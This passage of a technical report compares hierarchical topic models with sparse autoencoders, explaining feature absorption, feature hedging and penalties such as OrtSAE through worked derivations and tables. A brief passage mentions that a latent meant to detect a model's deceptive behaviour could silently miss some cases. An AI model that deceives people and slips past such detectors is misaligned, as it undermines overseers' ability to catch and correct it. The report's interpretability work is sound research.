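The last two columns are the most informative comparison, because only the decoder changes. Changing it reduced repetition in all five collections. Coherence between parents and children, based on how often their words occur together, also improved in all five, so the children didn't just become unrelated to their parents. However, the new decoder uses the neighbouring levels' top words to discourage repetition, and the diversity score counts repeated top words. A better score therefore shows that the decoder works as intended, but not that readers find the tree more useful.

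Different papers can also report conflicting scores for the same model. On 20 Newsgroups, Eshima and Mochihashi gave nTSNTM an overlap of only 0.01, while Wu and colleagues gave it a diversity of 0.745, much lower than a model with almost no overlap would get. The two groups prepared the text and scored the topics differently, so a single score is weak evidence of how much a model repeats words in general.

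Deng (2025) aims to improve how words are assigned to levels in a model for comparing brands in online reviews. It uses a hierarchical Pólya urn, a process in which drawing a word makes further draws of related words more likely. General words tend to build up around the root and specific words around the leaves. Like TraCo's decoder, the urn encourages a division between levels, whereas hLDA lets the division emerge from the data.

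### When repetition is useful

The main argument for leaving a parent's words out of its child topics is that a document can get those words from the parent. If "model" makes up 4 percent of every document in a branch, the parent can account for all of its occurrences, and repeating the word in ten children doesn't improve the fit. Without the parent's words, the children's top words show how the children differ from one another. Repetition also makes it harder to determine which level each occurrence of a word came from, as in the example of trees A and B.

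This argument assumes that documents use the parent and child together. Kim, Zhang and colleagues mention a model by Adams and colleagues (2010) that generates each document from a single node of the tree. The child must then contain the word "model" at its full rate of 4 percent, because its documents can't get the word from any other topic. An inheritance prior helps here because a child with few documents can start from its parent's frequencies instead of learning them again.

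The other argument for repetition is that people often read topics one at a time, and "inch" and "resolution" are clearer next to "screen" than alone. Eshima and Mochihashi similarly say that parent and child topics need some words in common to be coherent, so the lowest overlap isn't always the best.

Eshima and Mochihashi also tested whether people could match child topics to their parents. Crowdsourced workers saw four words from each of several BBC News child topics and sorted these topics into two groups, each represented by words from a parent. ihLDA did about as well as the best existing model or better, but hLDA was competitive despite having an overlap of only 0.03. They attribute hLDA's performance to its many very specific topics. The result gives little support to the idea that people need a large overlap to recognise a parent and child, though it doesn't show that repetition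 is unnecessary.

A tree can also store each word only once and still be easy to read if software displays a child's words next to its parent's, or prints the mixture of the two that a typical document uses. A child topic containing "inch" and "resolution" would then appear with "screen", even though only the parent contains that word. This works for people reading a list of topics, but not for a program that uses the child topic alone to find documents about screens.

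## What is feature absorption in a sparse autoencoder, and why does it happen?

Researchers often use a single SAE latent as a detector. If a latent fires on "snake", "salt" and "seven", it looks like a "starts with S" latent, and they might use it to find every word that a language model represents as starting with S. In *A is for Absorption* (2024, later at NeurIPS 2025), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed that such latents unexpectedly fail to fire on some words that fit the pattern. They named this problem feature absorption. The earlier "punctuation" latent that doesn't fire on commas is an example. They studied first letters because the right answer is known for every word.

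### The "starts with S" latent and the word "short"

Gemma 2 2B is a small language model from Google, and Gemma Scope is a public set of SAEs for it. Chanin and colleagues showed the model a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T, and then asked it for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect that first letter from the model's activations. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space that represents, for instance, "starts with S".

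One of the SAEs, in layer 3, has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 59 fire on each token (a word or part of a word). Its latent 6510 detects words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases detected. But latent 6510 doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, latent 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

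The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle), about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

To test whether the model uses this content, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time, setting each to zero. They measured the change in the difference between the model's raw score for the correct letter and its average score for the other 25. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE wouldn't itself change the answer. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant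 effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the S content in latent 1085, not from the rest of what that latent represents.

### The absorption rate

A letter can have more than one main latent without any absorption. In one layer-0 SAE, for example, one latent fires on words with a lowercase "l" and another on words with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, and it does little harm here because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter. Chanin and colleagues designed their measure of absorption to allow for it:

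1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best one, and add another whenever it raises the F1 score of a probe restricted to these latents by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these tokens, or a random 200 if there are more, estimate how much each latent affects the model's answer.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.

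The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe correctly identifies}}.$$

The rate is 6 percent if the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 meet the last condition.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs, which have more latents, and in sparser ones, where fewer latents fire at once. A wider SAE can have more latents for single words, and each of these can absorb the feature for its word's first letter.

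A low absorption rate doesn't guarantee a good detector, though. SAEs with many active latents tended to have first-letter latents with high recall and low precision. If a latent for S fires on too many words, it misses few words that start with S, so few cases can count as absorbed.

The rate probably also understates the problem, because it misses cases where two latents share the absorbed content or where the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, where it gives its answer, so ablating a latent at the word's own position has little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much of the probe direction each latent contributes, which works in every layer but wouldn't show that the model uses the contribution. They chose the thresholds by inspecting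 examples and say that a range of values would work about as well. The required lead of 1.0, for instance, could be anything from 0.5 to 3.0.

Newer measurements suggest that the weak-firing cases are common. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured first-letter absorption in an existing SAE for the language model Mistral-7B. The rate was 17.0 percent when they counted only cases where all the main latents were below a firing threshold, but 66.1 percent on a measure that includes partial contributions from other latents.

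They also measured absorption for ten families of concepts besides spelling, such as weekdays, countries, colours and animals. In GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller model, the best of three conventional SAE designs had 46.4 percent absorption on the measure that includes partial cases. Their own design, in which latents switch on in groups, had 23.9 percent, with slightly worse reconstruction. This comparison somewhat favours the new design, because they scored a whole group of six decoder directions as one unit but scored the other SAEs' latents one by one.

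Small differences between absorption scores should be treated with caution. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the main metrics in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, and found that two were unfit for use and most others were noisier than researchers assume. Chanin left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring overall quality. The audit therefore gives no estimate of how much an absorption score varies by chance, though the gaps that Dalili and Mahdavi report are large.

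### A toy model with four features

Nobody knows the true features in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues also built artificial data with four known features. Each feature has its own direction in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the others. Feature 0 is present in 25 percent of inputs and each of the others in 5 percent. Each input is the sum of the directions of its features. The researchers then trained an SAE with four latents, one for each feature.

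When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 a child of feature 0, so that it occurred only when feature 0 did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", while keeping feature 1's overall frequency at 5 percent. The parent latent now fired only when the parent was present without the child, and the child latent's decoder direction was a mixture of parent and child. The SAE still recovered the two independent features.

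The explanation is that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without making reconstruction worse. Let $g$ be the general feature's direction and $s$ the specific one's, both of length 1. In their proof, Chanin and colleagues consider a range of SAEs with different degrees of absorption, $\delta$, from 0 for none to 1 for full:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ |
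| Child | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ |

On an input with only the parent, $g$, the parent latent has value 1 and the child latent 0, which gives back $g$. On an input with both, $g + s$, the parent latent has value $1-\delta$ and the child latent has value 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. But the two values add up to $2-\delta$, and the usual sparsity penalty, called L1, is proportional to this sum. In the toy data, the parent occurs alone in 20 percent of inputs and with the child in 5 percent, so the expected sum is

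$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta).$$

The penalty falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, so any training method that lowers the penalty favors a larger $\delta$.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer, however. With full absorption its length is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If length were free, an SAE could cut its penalty on any feature just by using longer decoder directions and smaller values, so SAE designers usually fix the length at 1 or include it in the penalty. With unit-length decoder directions, the child latent needs a value of 1.41 to produce $g+s$, and the expected sum is about 0.27:

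| Degree of absorption | Expected sum, free decoder length | Expected sum, unit length | Average number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\delta = 0$) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| Half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| Full ($\delta = 1$) | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

So unit-length directions reduce the incentive from 0.05 to about 0.03 but don't remove it. The last column matters for SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their values. For these SAEs, half absorption has no benefit because both latents still fire, but full absorption reduces the number of active latents by one whenever the child is present.

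Chanin and colleagues tested an SAE of this type on a larger toy problem with 12 features, allowing two active latents per input on average, and again found absorption. The feature frequencies explain why. The parent was present in 40 percent of inputs, the child in 60 percent of those, and each of the other ten features in 15 percent. One latent per feature would need 2.14 active latents on average, which exceeds the limit, while full absorption needs only 1.9.

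The proof compares SAEs of one particular form, so it shows that absorption is better than a clean separation but not that it is the best possible arrangement. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a more general argument that applies to SAEs with unit-length decoder directions and an L1 penalty. In an optimal solution, no latent can be active only when another one is, whatever the angle between their directions, unless the directions are identical. A "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that both fire on labradors would break this rule. Absorption satisfies it by making the "dog" latent fire only on other dogs, so the two never fire together. Dorrell's analysis ignores the limitations of a real encoder, but in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, no pair among the 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test broke the rule. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary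 Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also connects hierarchical concepts with absorption, and uses the connection to explain why absorption persists even with careful training.

A similar parent-and-child setup gave a less clear result in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), where the SAEs neither recovered all the features nor merged them in pairs. At most 3.6 percent of the true features in a run had their own latent with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The paper acknowledges that it has not reconciled this result with the work on absorption.

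### When the parent latent fires weakly

In the basic toy model every feature has the same strength whenever it is present. Chanin and colleagues also let the parent's strength vary, which produced what they call partial absorption:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
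| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

If the child's decoder direction has unit length, these values imply that the child latent supplies about 0.78 of the parent's content each time it fires. The parent latent supplies the rest: 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the strength is 0.75, the child latent already supplies enough, so the parent latent doesn't fire. A researcher who set a firing threshold of 0.3 would conclude that the parent was absent from all three inputs that include the child.

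Absorption can also happen when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another test, the child feature appeared without the parent in 5 percent of its occurrences. When both features were present, the parent latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1, so the child latent supplied about a third of the parent's content. The child latent also adds some parent content when the parent is absent, and this error may be why the absorption was weaker.

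### When one shared direction replaces the children

The opposite can also happen, with the specific features disappearing into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this parent absorption and calculate when it is cheaper than keeping the children separate. In their model, a family such as fruit has a shared direction $v$, and each child, such as apple or pear, is $v$ plus a difference of its own, $\alpha r_i$. The directions $v$ and $r_i$ all have length 1 and are at right angles, so $\alpha$ measures how much the children differ. When $k$ children are active, the input is

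$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of active children. The SAE pays a price $\lambda$ for each active latent, plus the squared reconstruction error. It has two options:

- **Separate child latents** reconstruct the input exactly with $k$ active latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$.
- **One shared latent** reconstructs $kv$ but loses all the differences, at a cost of $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$.

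The shared latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For two active children the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and for four it is $\tfrac{4}{3}\alpha^2$. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and a price of $\lambda = 0.4$, the costs are:

| Active children | Threshold for $\lambda$ | Separate child latents | One shared latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

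The SAE should therefore keep two children separate but merge four. There is no threshold when only one child is active, because the shared latent then saves nothing and loses the child's difference. Parent absorption therefore differs from the "short" case, where each token is only one word. In this model, each separate child latent also contains the shared direction $v$, as the "short" latent contains the S direction. The formula therefore compares two solutions that both lack a separate parent latent alongside the children, and doesn't predict when an SAE will properly separate parent and child.

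The formula also applies only to pure strategies, in which the SAE has either child latents alone or the shared latent alone. Zhang and colleagues show that a mixture of the shared latent and some of the differences never beats both pure strategies on the same input. But the better strategy can differ between inputs. At a sparsity penalty of 0.4, an SAE with both kinds of latent could use the child latents when two children are active and the shared latent when four are, which would give a lower overall loss than either pure strategy. A trained SAE may therefore keep its child latents even past the threshold.

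In a synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues varied the family size and $\alpha^2$ over 30 combinations and found the sparsity penalty at which the shared latent gave a lower loss for half of the inputs with at least two active children. The formula predicted this penalty to within 5.3 percent in every combination. The test computes the loss of each strategy directly, so it mainly checks the algebra. In a harder test with trained SAEs, the switch between strategies came within one step of the predicted sparsity setting in 12 of 16 combinations. The four misses were all in families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a shared latent alongside latents for the differences.

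The evidence from a real language model is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested Pythia-160m, a small open model, on 50 word families from the lexical database WordNet. They preregistered a prediction that the higher a family's threshold, the less often its members would share the same top latent, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was actually +0.41. They traced much of this to family size, since all the members of a small family are more likely to share a top latent by chance.

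They then developed a different measure, which compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the family's shared direction and its individual children. After controlling for family size, its correlation with the threshold was −0.681 in layer 6 and −0.933 in layer 11. They fixed the method before testing new families, where they found correlations of −0.605 and −0.914. Random groupings of words didn't reproduce these correlations, so the choice of measure alone doesn't explain them.

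The evidence for the formula is still only indirect. The number of active children could not be observed, so the test used the size of the family for $k$. With family size held constant, the threshold varies mainly with $\alpha^2$, so this is only a weak test of the factor $k/(k-1)$. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations also had the same median effect on its output as adding a child direction, so the effect can't be attributed to the parent direction in particular.

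### Feature hedging

An SAE can also blend two correlated features because it has too few latents for both. If only one of the features has a latent, that latent picks up part of the other feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025, *Feature Hedging*) call this feature hedging. It comes from the reconstruction error, not from the pressure for sparsity that causes absorption.

Their simplest example uses the same frequencies as the earlier toy model, with the parent alone in 20 percent of inputs and parent and child together in 5 percent, but the SAE has only one latent. If the latent represents only the parent, it misses the child in 5 percent of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Mixing in some of the child can lower this error. With no penalty or bias, and the same direction for encoder and decoder, the best mixture has about 0.24 units of child for each unit of parent,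 which reduces the error to 0.038. In the trained SAE, the latent's similarity to the child was also about a quarter of its similarity to the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because adding some of the child doesn't make the latent fire more often.

Hedging can also happen between features that aren't in a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other, which has no latent of its own. If they tend to occur together but can also occur separately, the latent picks up a positive amount, though a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this when the correlation is weak.

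Hedging and absorption affect the parent latent's encoder and decoder differently. Hedging mixes the child into both directions, while absorption leaves the decoder direction clean but gives the encoder a negative component of the child, which stops the latent from firing when the child is present. Because hedging changes the decoder, Chanin and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs but still present at the largest width they tested, 65,536 latents. Absorption gets worse with width, so making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. They also found this trade-off in Matryoshka SAEs, which train small groups of latents to reconstruct the input on their own.

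Zhang and colleagues describe hedging differently, as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. They rule it out in Pythia-160m because the two directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But under the original definition, hedging changes both directions in the same way, so we would expect high similarity with or without it. Some of the shared directions they found could therefore come from having too few latents rather than from the penalty on using them.

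## Is a root that collects common words the same phenomenon as feature absorption?

A root that collects common words is closer to the opposite of feature absorption. A shared root topic takes "the" out of the specific topics and stores it once, where every document can use it. In feature absorption, general content moves into a specific latent. For example, the "short" latent acquires its own copy of "starts with S", and the general "starts with S" latent stops firing on "short".

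Feature absorption and a root that collects common words come from the same kind of trade-off. When general and specific content occur together, a model can store the general content once and use two components each time, or copy it into every specific component and use only one. Both options can fit the data equally well, so the choice depends on what the training objective penalises. A topic model with a small $\eta$ penalises the extra copies, while an SAE penalises the use of an extra component.

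No published work appears to compare the root topic with feature absorption. The closest work is Girrbach and Akata's derivation, which connects SAEs with topic models but covers only flat topic models.

### What the two objectives penalise

In a topic model, a document's proportions add up to one. If the "neuron" document takes its function words from the root, its proportions are one half root and one half child. If the child has its own copy of "the", the proportions are zero root and one child. A uniform document-level prior gives every division the same density, so it does not penalise using the root as well as the child. The topic-word prior does penalise such copies when $\eta$ is small.

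Girrbach and Akata's derivation lets us compare an SAE's penalties with these. Their continuous topic model represents a document as an embedding $x$ instead of a set of words. The embedding is the sum of many small contributions plus noise. Each contribution points in the direction of one topic and has a random strength. As the contributions become more numerous and smaller, the model simplifies to a total strength $A$ for each document and shares $\theta_k$ that divide this total among the topics. The value of latent $k$ is then $f_k = A\theta_k$.

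The most probable values for a given embedding are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_k f_k d_k\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda A + (1-\kappa)\log A + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The next two come from a gamma prior on the total strength, with shape $\kappa$ and rate $\lambda$. The last comes from a Dirichlet prior on the shares. Setting $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ to 1 removes both logarithms. Since $A$ is the sum of the latents' values, the remaining terms are the reconstruction error and an L1 penalty, which together make up the standard SAE objective.

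So the L1 penalty corresponds to a uniform prior on the shares, the same document-level prior under which "the" went to the root in the earlier two-document example. The L1 penalty is the same for one active latent as for several whose values add up to the same total. The pressure towards absorption comes from the prior on the total, and LDA has no such prior.

In the toy model with unit-length decoder directions, full absorption cuts this total from 2 to 1.41 when the parent and child features are both present. This lowers the penalty by $0.59\lambda$, and the prior on the shares has no effect. A topic model has no such reduction, because a document with 20 words still has 20 words however many topics they come from.

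| | hLDA | SAE with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount of content | Fixed by the document's length | Penalised in proportion to its size |
| Division among components | Dirichlet or stick-breaking prior, often favouring use of the root | Uniform prior |
| Repeated content | Penalised when $\eta$ is small | No penalty |
| Arrangement of components | Tree with a shared root | Flat list |

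The third row matters as much as the first. SAE training usually limits the length of each decoder direction but doesn't compare directions with each other. Once an SAE has a latent for "short", adding some of the S direction to it incurs no penalty. In Girrbach and Akata's model, the topic directions are fixed parameters with no prior. The basic version of LDA they compare it with has no prior on its topics either, so the missing penalty doesn't necessarily come from replacing words with embeddings.

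To simplify the model, Girrbach and Akata assume that $\kappa$ is large, so that the contributions a document receives closely match its intended shares, but they then set $\kappa$ to 1 to obtain the L1 penalty. At that value, a document intended to be split evenly between two topics would get more than 90 percent of its strength from one of them about 41 percent of the time. This weakens the claim that the SAE objective follows from the full generative model, but it doesn't affect the comparison in the table, which depends only on the final objective.

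Many recent SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. Girrbach and Akata describe a similar derivation for these SAEs, with a hard limit on how many topics a document can use. The closest equivalent in a topic model is a document-level prior with $\alpha$ well below 1, which favours documents that come almost entirely from one topic.

### Reversing the two-document example

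If this explanation is right, penalizing documents for using two topics should produce something like absorption in a topic model. We can test this on the earlier "neuron" and "market" documents, each of which is half "the". With $\alpha = 1$ at both levels and $\eta = 0.1$, a root containing every "the" was 382 times as probable as an empty root.

If $\alpha$ is instead 0.01 and everything else stays the same, the prior probability that a document's second word comes from the same level as its first is 99 percent. The table also includes $\alpha = 50$, which matches the strict prior that Blei and colleagues used for their printed trees.

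| $\alpha$ | Prior chance that a 20-word document uses only one level | Odds from the levels, favouring copies | Odds from the words, favouring a shared root | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001% | 29 | 13 trillion | 450 billion to 1 for the shared root |
| 1 | 10% | 34 billion | 13 trillion | 382 to 1 for the shared root |
| 0.1 | 72% | 57 trillion | 13 trillion | 4.3 to 1 for copies |
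| 0.01 | 97% | 8,200 trillion | 13 trillion | 627 to 1 for copies |

The most probable of these arrangements changes at an $\alpha$ of about 0.18. Below that, it keeps "the" in both children, even though both documents can still use the root and $\eta$ still penalises the second copy.

This calculation is new to this report. It compares single arrangements of all forty words, and adding up the many similar arrangements would give somewhat different odds. When $\alpha$ is 0.01, two other arrangements are exactly as probable as the empty root. In each, one document is entirely at the root and the other is entirely in its child topic. "The" is still in two topics, so these are copies as well.

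An absorbed latent still fires on other inputs, so an empty root isn't quite the same. The match is closer if we add two documents, each with its own branch and containing 20 uses of "the" and nothing else. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the model favours putting these two documents at the root while "neuron" and "market" keep their own copies of "the", by a factor of about 120 over a root with all sixty uses of "the". The root topic then contains only "the", but it supplies "the" only to documents without a special word, just as the general latent in Chanin and colleagues' toy model fires only when the specific feature is absent. With $\alpha = 1$, the preference reverses again, and the root with all sixty is about 2,000 times as probable.

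More data makes the effect stronger. Once the topics are well established, each new document with 10 uses of "the" and 10 of "neuron" multiplies the odds in favour of copies by about 86 when $\alpha$ is 0.01, and the odds in favour of the shared root by about 5.7 when $\alpha$ is 1. The document-level prior applies to every document, while the penalty for storing "the" in a child topic applies mainly to the first few copies. An SAE trains on hundreds of millions of activations, so a one-time penalty on repeated content would have little influence compared with a sparsity penalty that applies to every activation.

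Similar copying occurs in real topic models. The flat LDA model that Blei and colleagues fitted had "the" in all ten printed topics. In the patent experiments, an asymmetric prior that gave one topic a higher probability largely removed such copies. These flat models are better counterparts of feature absorption than hLDA's root is.

### Making repetition costly in an SAE

The reverse test is to penalise repeated content in an SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) did this in *OrtSAE* by penalising overlap between decoder directions. They expected absorption to make latents too similar, since an absorbing latent contains part of another latent's direction.

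Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents at each training step would be too slow, so the method divides the latents at random into eight groups. Within each group, it finds each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other, squares it and averages the results. The groups change at every step, and any two latents share a group about one time in eight. Because the penalty is part of the loss throughout training, its effect doesn't fade as the amount of data grows, unlike that of an ordinary prior on the directions.

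They built OrtSAE on BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents by keeping only the largest latent values across a batch of inputs. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 70 active latents, the new penalty reduced absorption by 65 percent. The table gives their results for layer 20 of two models at the same sparsity. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and the nearest other decoder direction.

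| SAE | Gemma 2 2B: similarity | Gemma 2 2B: absorption | Llama 3 8B: similarity | Llama 3 8B: absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with an L1 penalty | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.517 | 0.490 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.327 | 0.148 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.149 | 0.022 |

Comparing OrtSAE with BatchTopK best isolates the effect of the new penalty. With OrtSAE, absorption was 57 percent lower in Gemma and 53 percent lower in Llama, while the share of variance explained was only 0.007 lower in each. Absorption also rose slightly when Korznikov and colleagues used more and smaller groups, so that each latent was compared with fewer others. These results are good evidence that unpenalized repetition contributes to absorption.

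Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs have more overlap than OrtSAE but much less absorption. One reason may be that absorption requires very little overlap. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, but its strong firing compensated for this. The square of 0.12 is 0.014, so a penalty on squared similarity hardly affects an overlap of that size.

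The toy model with one parent and one child shows the same weakness. Full absorption gives the 0.59 saving but also gives the parent and child directions a squared similarity of 0.5. If the child latent absorbs only a tenth of the parent's content, the saving is 16 percent of its full value, while the overlap penalty is 2 percent of its full value. For small amounts of absorption, the saving grows in proportion to the amount and the penalty grows with its square. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, some absorption would therefore always lower the total loss in this setting, however large the overlap penalty. OrtSAE limits the number of active latents instead, so partial absorption saves nothing as long as both latents still fire.

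A topic-word prior with a small $\eta$ does the opposite, penalizing the first use of a word in a topic more than later uses. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of three words, a child topic containing ten uses of "neuron" gives a first "the" a probability of about 1 percent. Once the topic also contains ten uses of "the", the next "the" has a probability of about 50 percent. The prior therefore tends to keep a word out of a topic, whereas the OrtSAE penalty tends to shrink an overlap without removing it.

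An overlap penalty also treats real similarity the same as absorption. If apple and pear have related directions in the language model, their latents should overlap, and pushing them apart would distort both. A topic-word prior has a similar drawback for a word that appears at different rates in two branches.

### Equal fits and the limit on absorption

The strongest parallel is that in both cases, fit alone doesn't determine where general content belongs. Trees A and B generated the same documents even though they assigned "the" and "model" to different levels. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, every degree of absorption gives an exact reconstruction. Training for a closer fit wouldn't help in either case, because the unwanted solution is already accurate.

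The two models also have a similar limit on how much the child can take over. In a topic tree, the limit is the smallest root share on the child's branch, because beyond that some document would need a negative amount of root. In a sparse autoencoder, latent values can't be negative either, so a parent latent can't subtract the excess when a child latent supplies too much of the parent's content. In both models, the child can therefore take over the most when the parent is always present in a similar proportion.

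### Is the decoder bias a better match for the root?

The root topic is available to every document, but most parent features are present in only some inputs. "Starts with S" applies to a small fraction of words, so it is more like a middle topic in hLDA, which is available to only some documents. A path that ends at a leaf must pass through the topic above it, just as every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S.

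The decoder bias, the constant $b$ that an SAE adds to every reconstruction, is the part of an SAE most like the root. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on data with two independent features, present in 25 and 20 percent of inputs. The latent learned the more frequent feature. The bias learned the other feature's direction with a strength of 0.2, equal to the fraction of inputs that contained it. This is the constant that minimizes the average squared error for that feature, reducing it from 0.20 to 0.16. Chanin and colleagues suggest treating the bias as a feature that is always on, which places it above every other feature in a hierarchy.

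An SAE's bias stores general content once, as the root does, and adds nothing to the sparsity penalty. If a feature had the same strength in every input, the bias could represent all of it, much as the root collects "the", and no latent would need a copy. This is a reason not to expect absorption of truly universal content.

But the bias adds the same amount to every input, whereas an hLDA document can take 20 or 80 percent of its words from the root. In this respect the bias is closer to the fixed background term in Girrbach and Akata's word model, or to SAGE's baseline, than to a root topic. The bias also can't help with "starts with S", because adding a constant amount of the S direction would be wrong both for words that start with S and for words that don't.

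### Misplaced words and missed detections

Topic models work with observed words, and assign each occurrence of "the" or "neuron" to one topic. An SAE receives general and specific content already added together in a single vector, with no list of the true features. Anyone can find the copies of "the" by reading the top words of ten topics, but Chanin and colleagues needed a labelled set of words, a trained probe and an ablation experiment to find the S direction inside the "short" latent.

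For this reason, the same kind of copying has different consequences. In the four-document example, someone who used the root topic to detect "the" would find only two of the four documents that contain it. But nobody needs the root for this, since the word itself is in the text. Having function words in the wrong topics mainly makes the topics harder to read and tell apart.

People use SAE latents because they can't observe the features directly. *Feature Hedging* gives the example of a latent that seems to represent US cities but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit. Someone reading a sample of its activations would see only correct detections and could easily conclude that it covers all US cities. The LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* raises the same concern about a latent for deceptive behaviour that misses an arbitrary subset of cases, such as deception on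 Mondays. Chanin and colleagues also warn against relying on latents where a missed case of bias or deception would matter.

The difference is smaller when researchers use SAEs to summarise collections of text. Girrbach and Akata argue that a latent is a thematic ingredient that combines with others, rather than an isolated concept. On this view, a "short" latent that also contains some "starts with S" is no more surprising than a neuroscience topic that contains "the". The latent would still be a poor detector, but it isn't used as one here.

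In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, including Blei, count the tokens in each document on which a latent fires above the 80th percentile of its nonzero values. One of their models runs LDA on these counts, treating latents as words. They consider some known weaknesses of SAEs less critical for this purpose, but they mention only poor performance on other tasks and evidence that some concepts aren't linear directions. They don't mention absorption here, and it would still affect the counts. If a city latent doesn't fire on "New York", documents about New York will have too few city counts, as if someone had deleted the word "city" from them. A topic can partly compensate by including both the city latent and the New York latent.

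Before fitting the topics, Zheng and colleagues also use a language model to remove latents that seem spurious or irrelevant to the subject, such as those for low-level grammar. This is much like deleting stopwords. Because it removes whole latents, it can't separate out grammatical content that a more specific latent has absorbed.

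## Does reserving a place for the parent prevent absorption?

Reserving a place for the parent can greatly reduce absorption, but no design tested so far has eliminated it in a real language or vision model. hLDA puts the root on every document's path, while a standard SAE treats all latents alike. Several methods give general latents a special position. The oldest predates SAEs, and its inventors used it to learn topic trees from text.

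### A penalty that follows the tree

*Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) arranges a dictionary of directions in a tree. Like an SAE, sparse coding reconstructs each input from a few directions, but it finds their values by solving an optimisation problem for each input instead of using an encoder. In the hierarchical version, a direction can contribute to a reconstruction only if all its ancestors do too. Chanin and colleagues call this a promising approach to absorption.

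Because the rule is hard to impose exactly, Jenatton and colleagues use a penalty that encourages it. Each node $j$ has a group $g_j$, which contains the node and everything below it. The values $f$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_j f_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \omega_j \,\lVert f_{g_j} \rVert,$$

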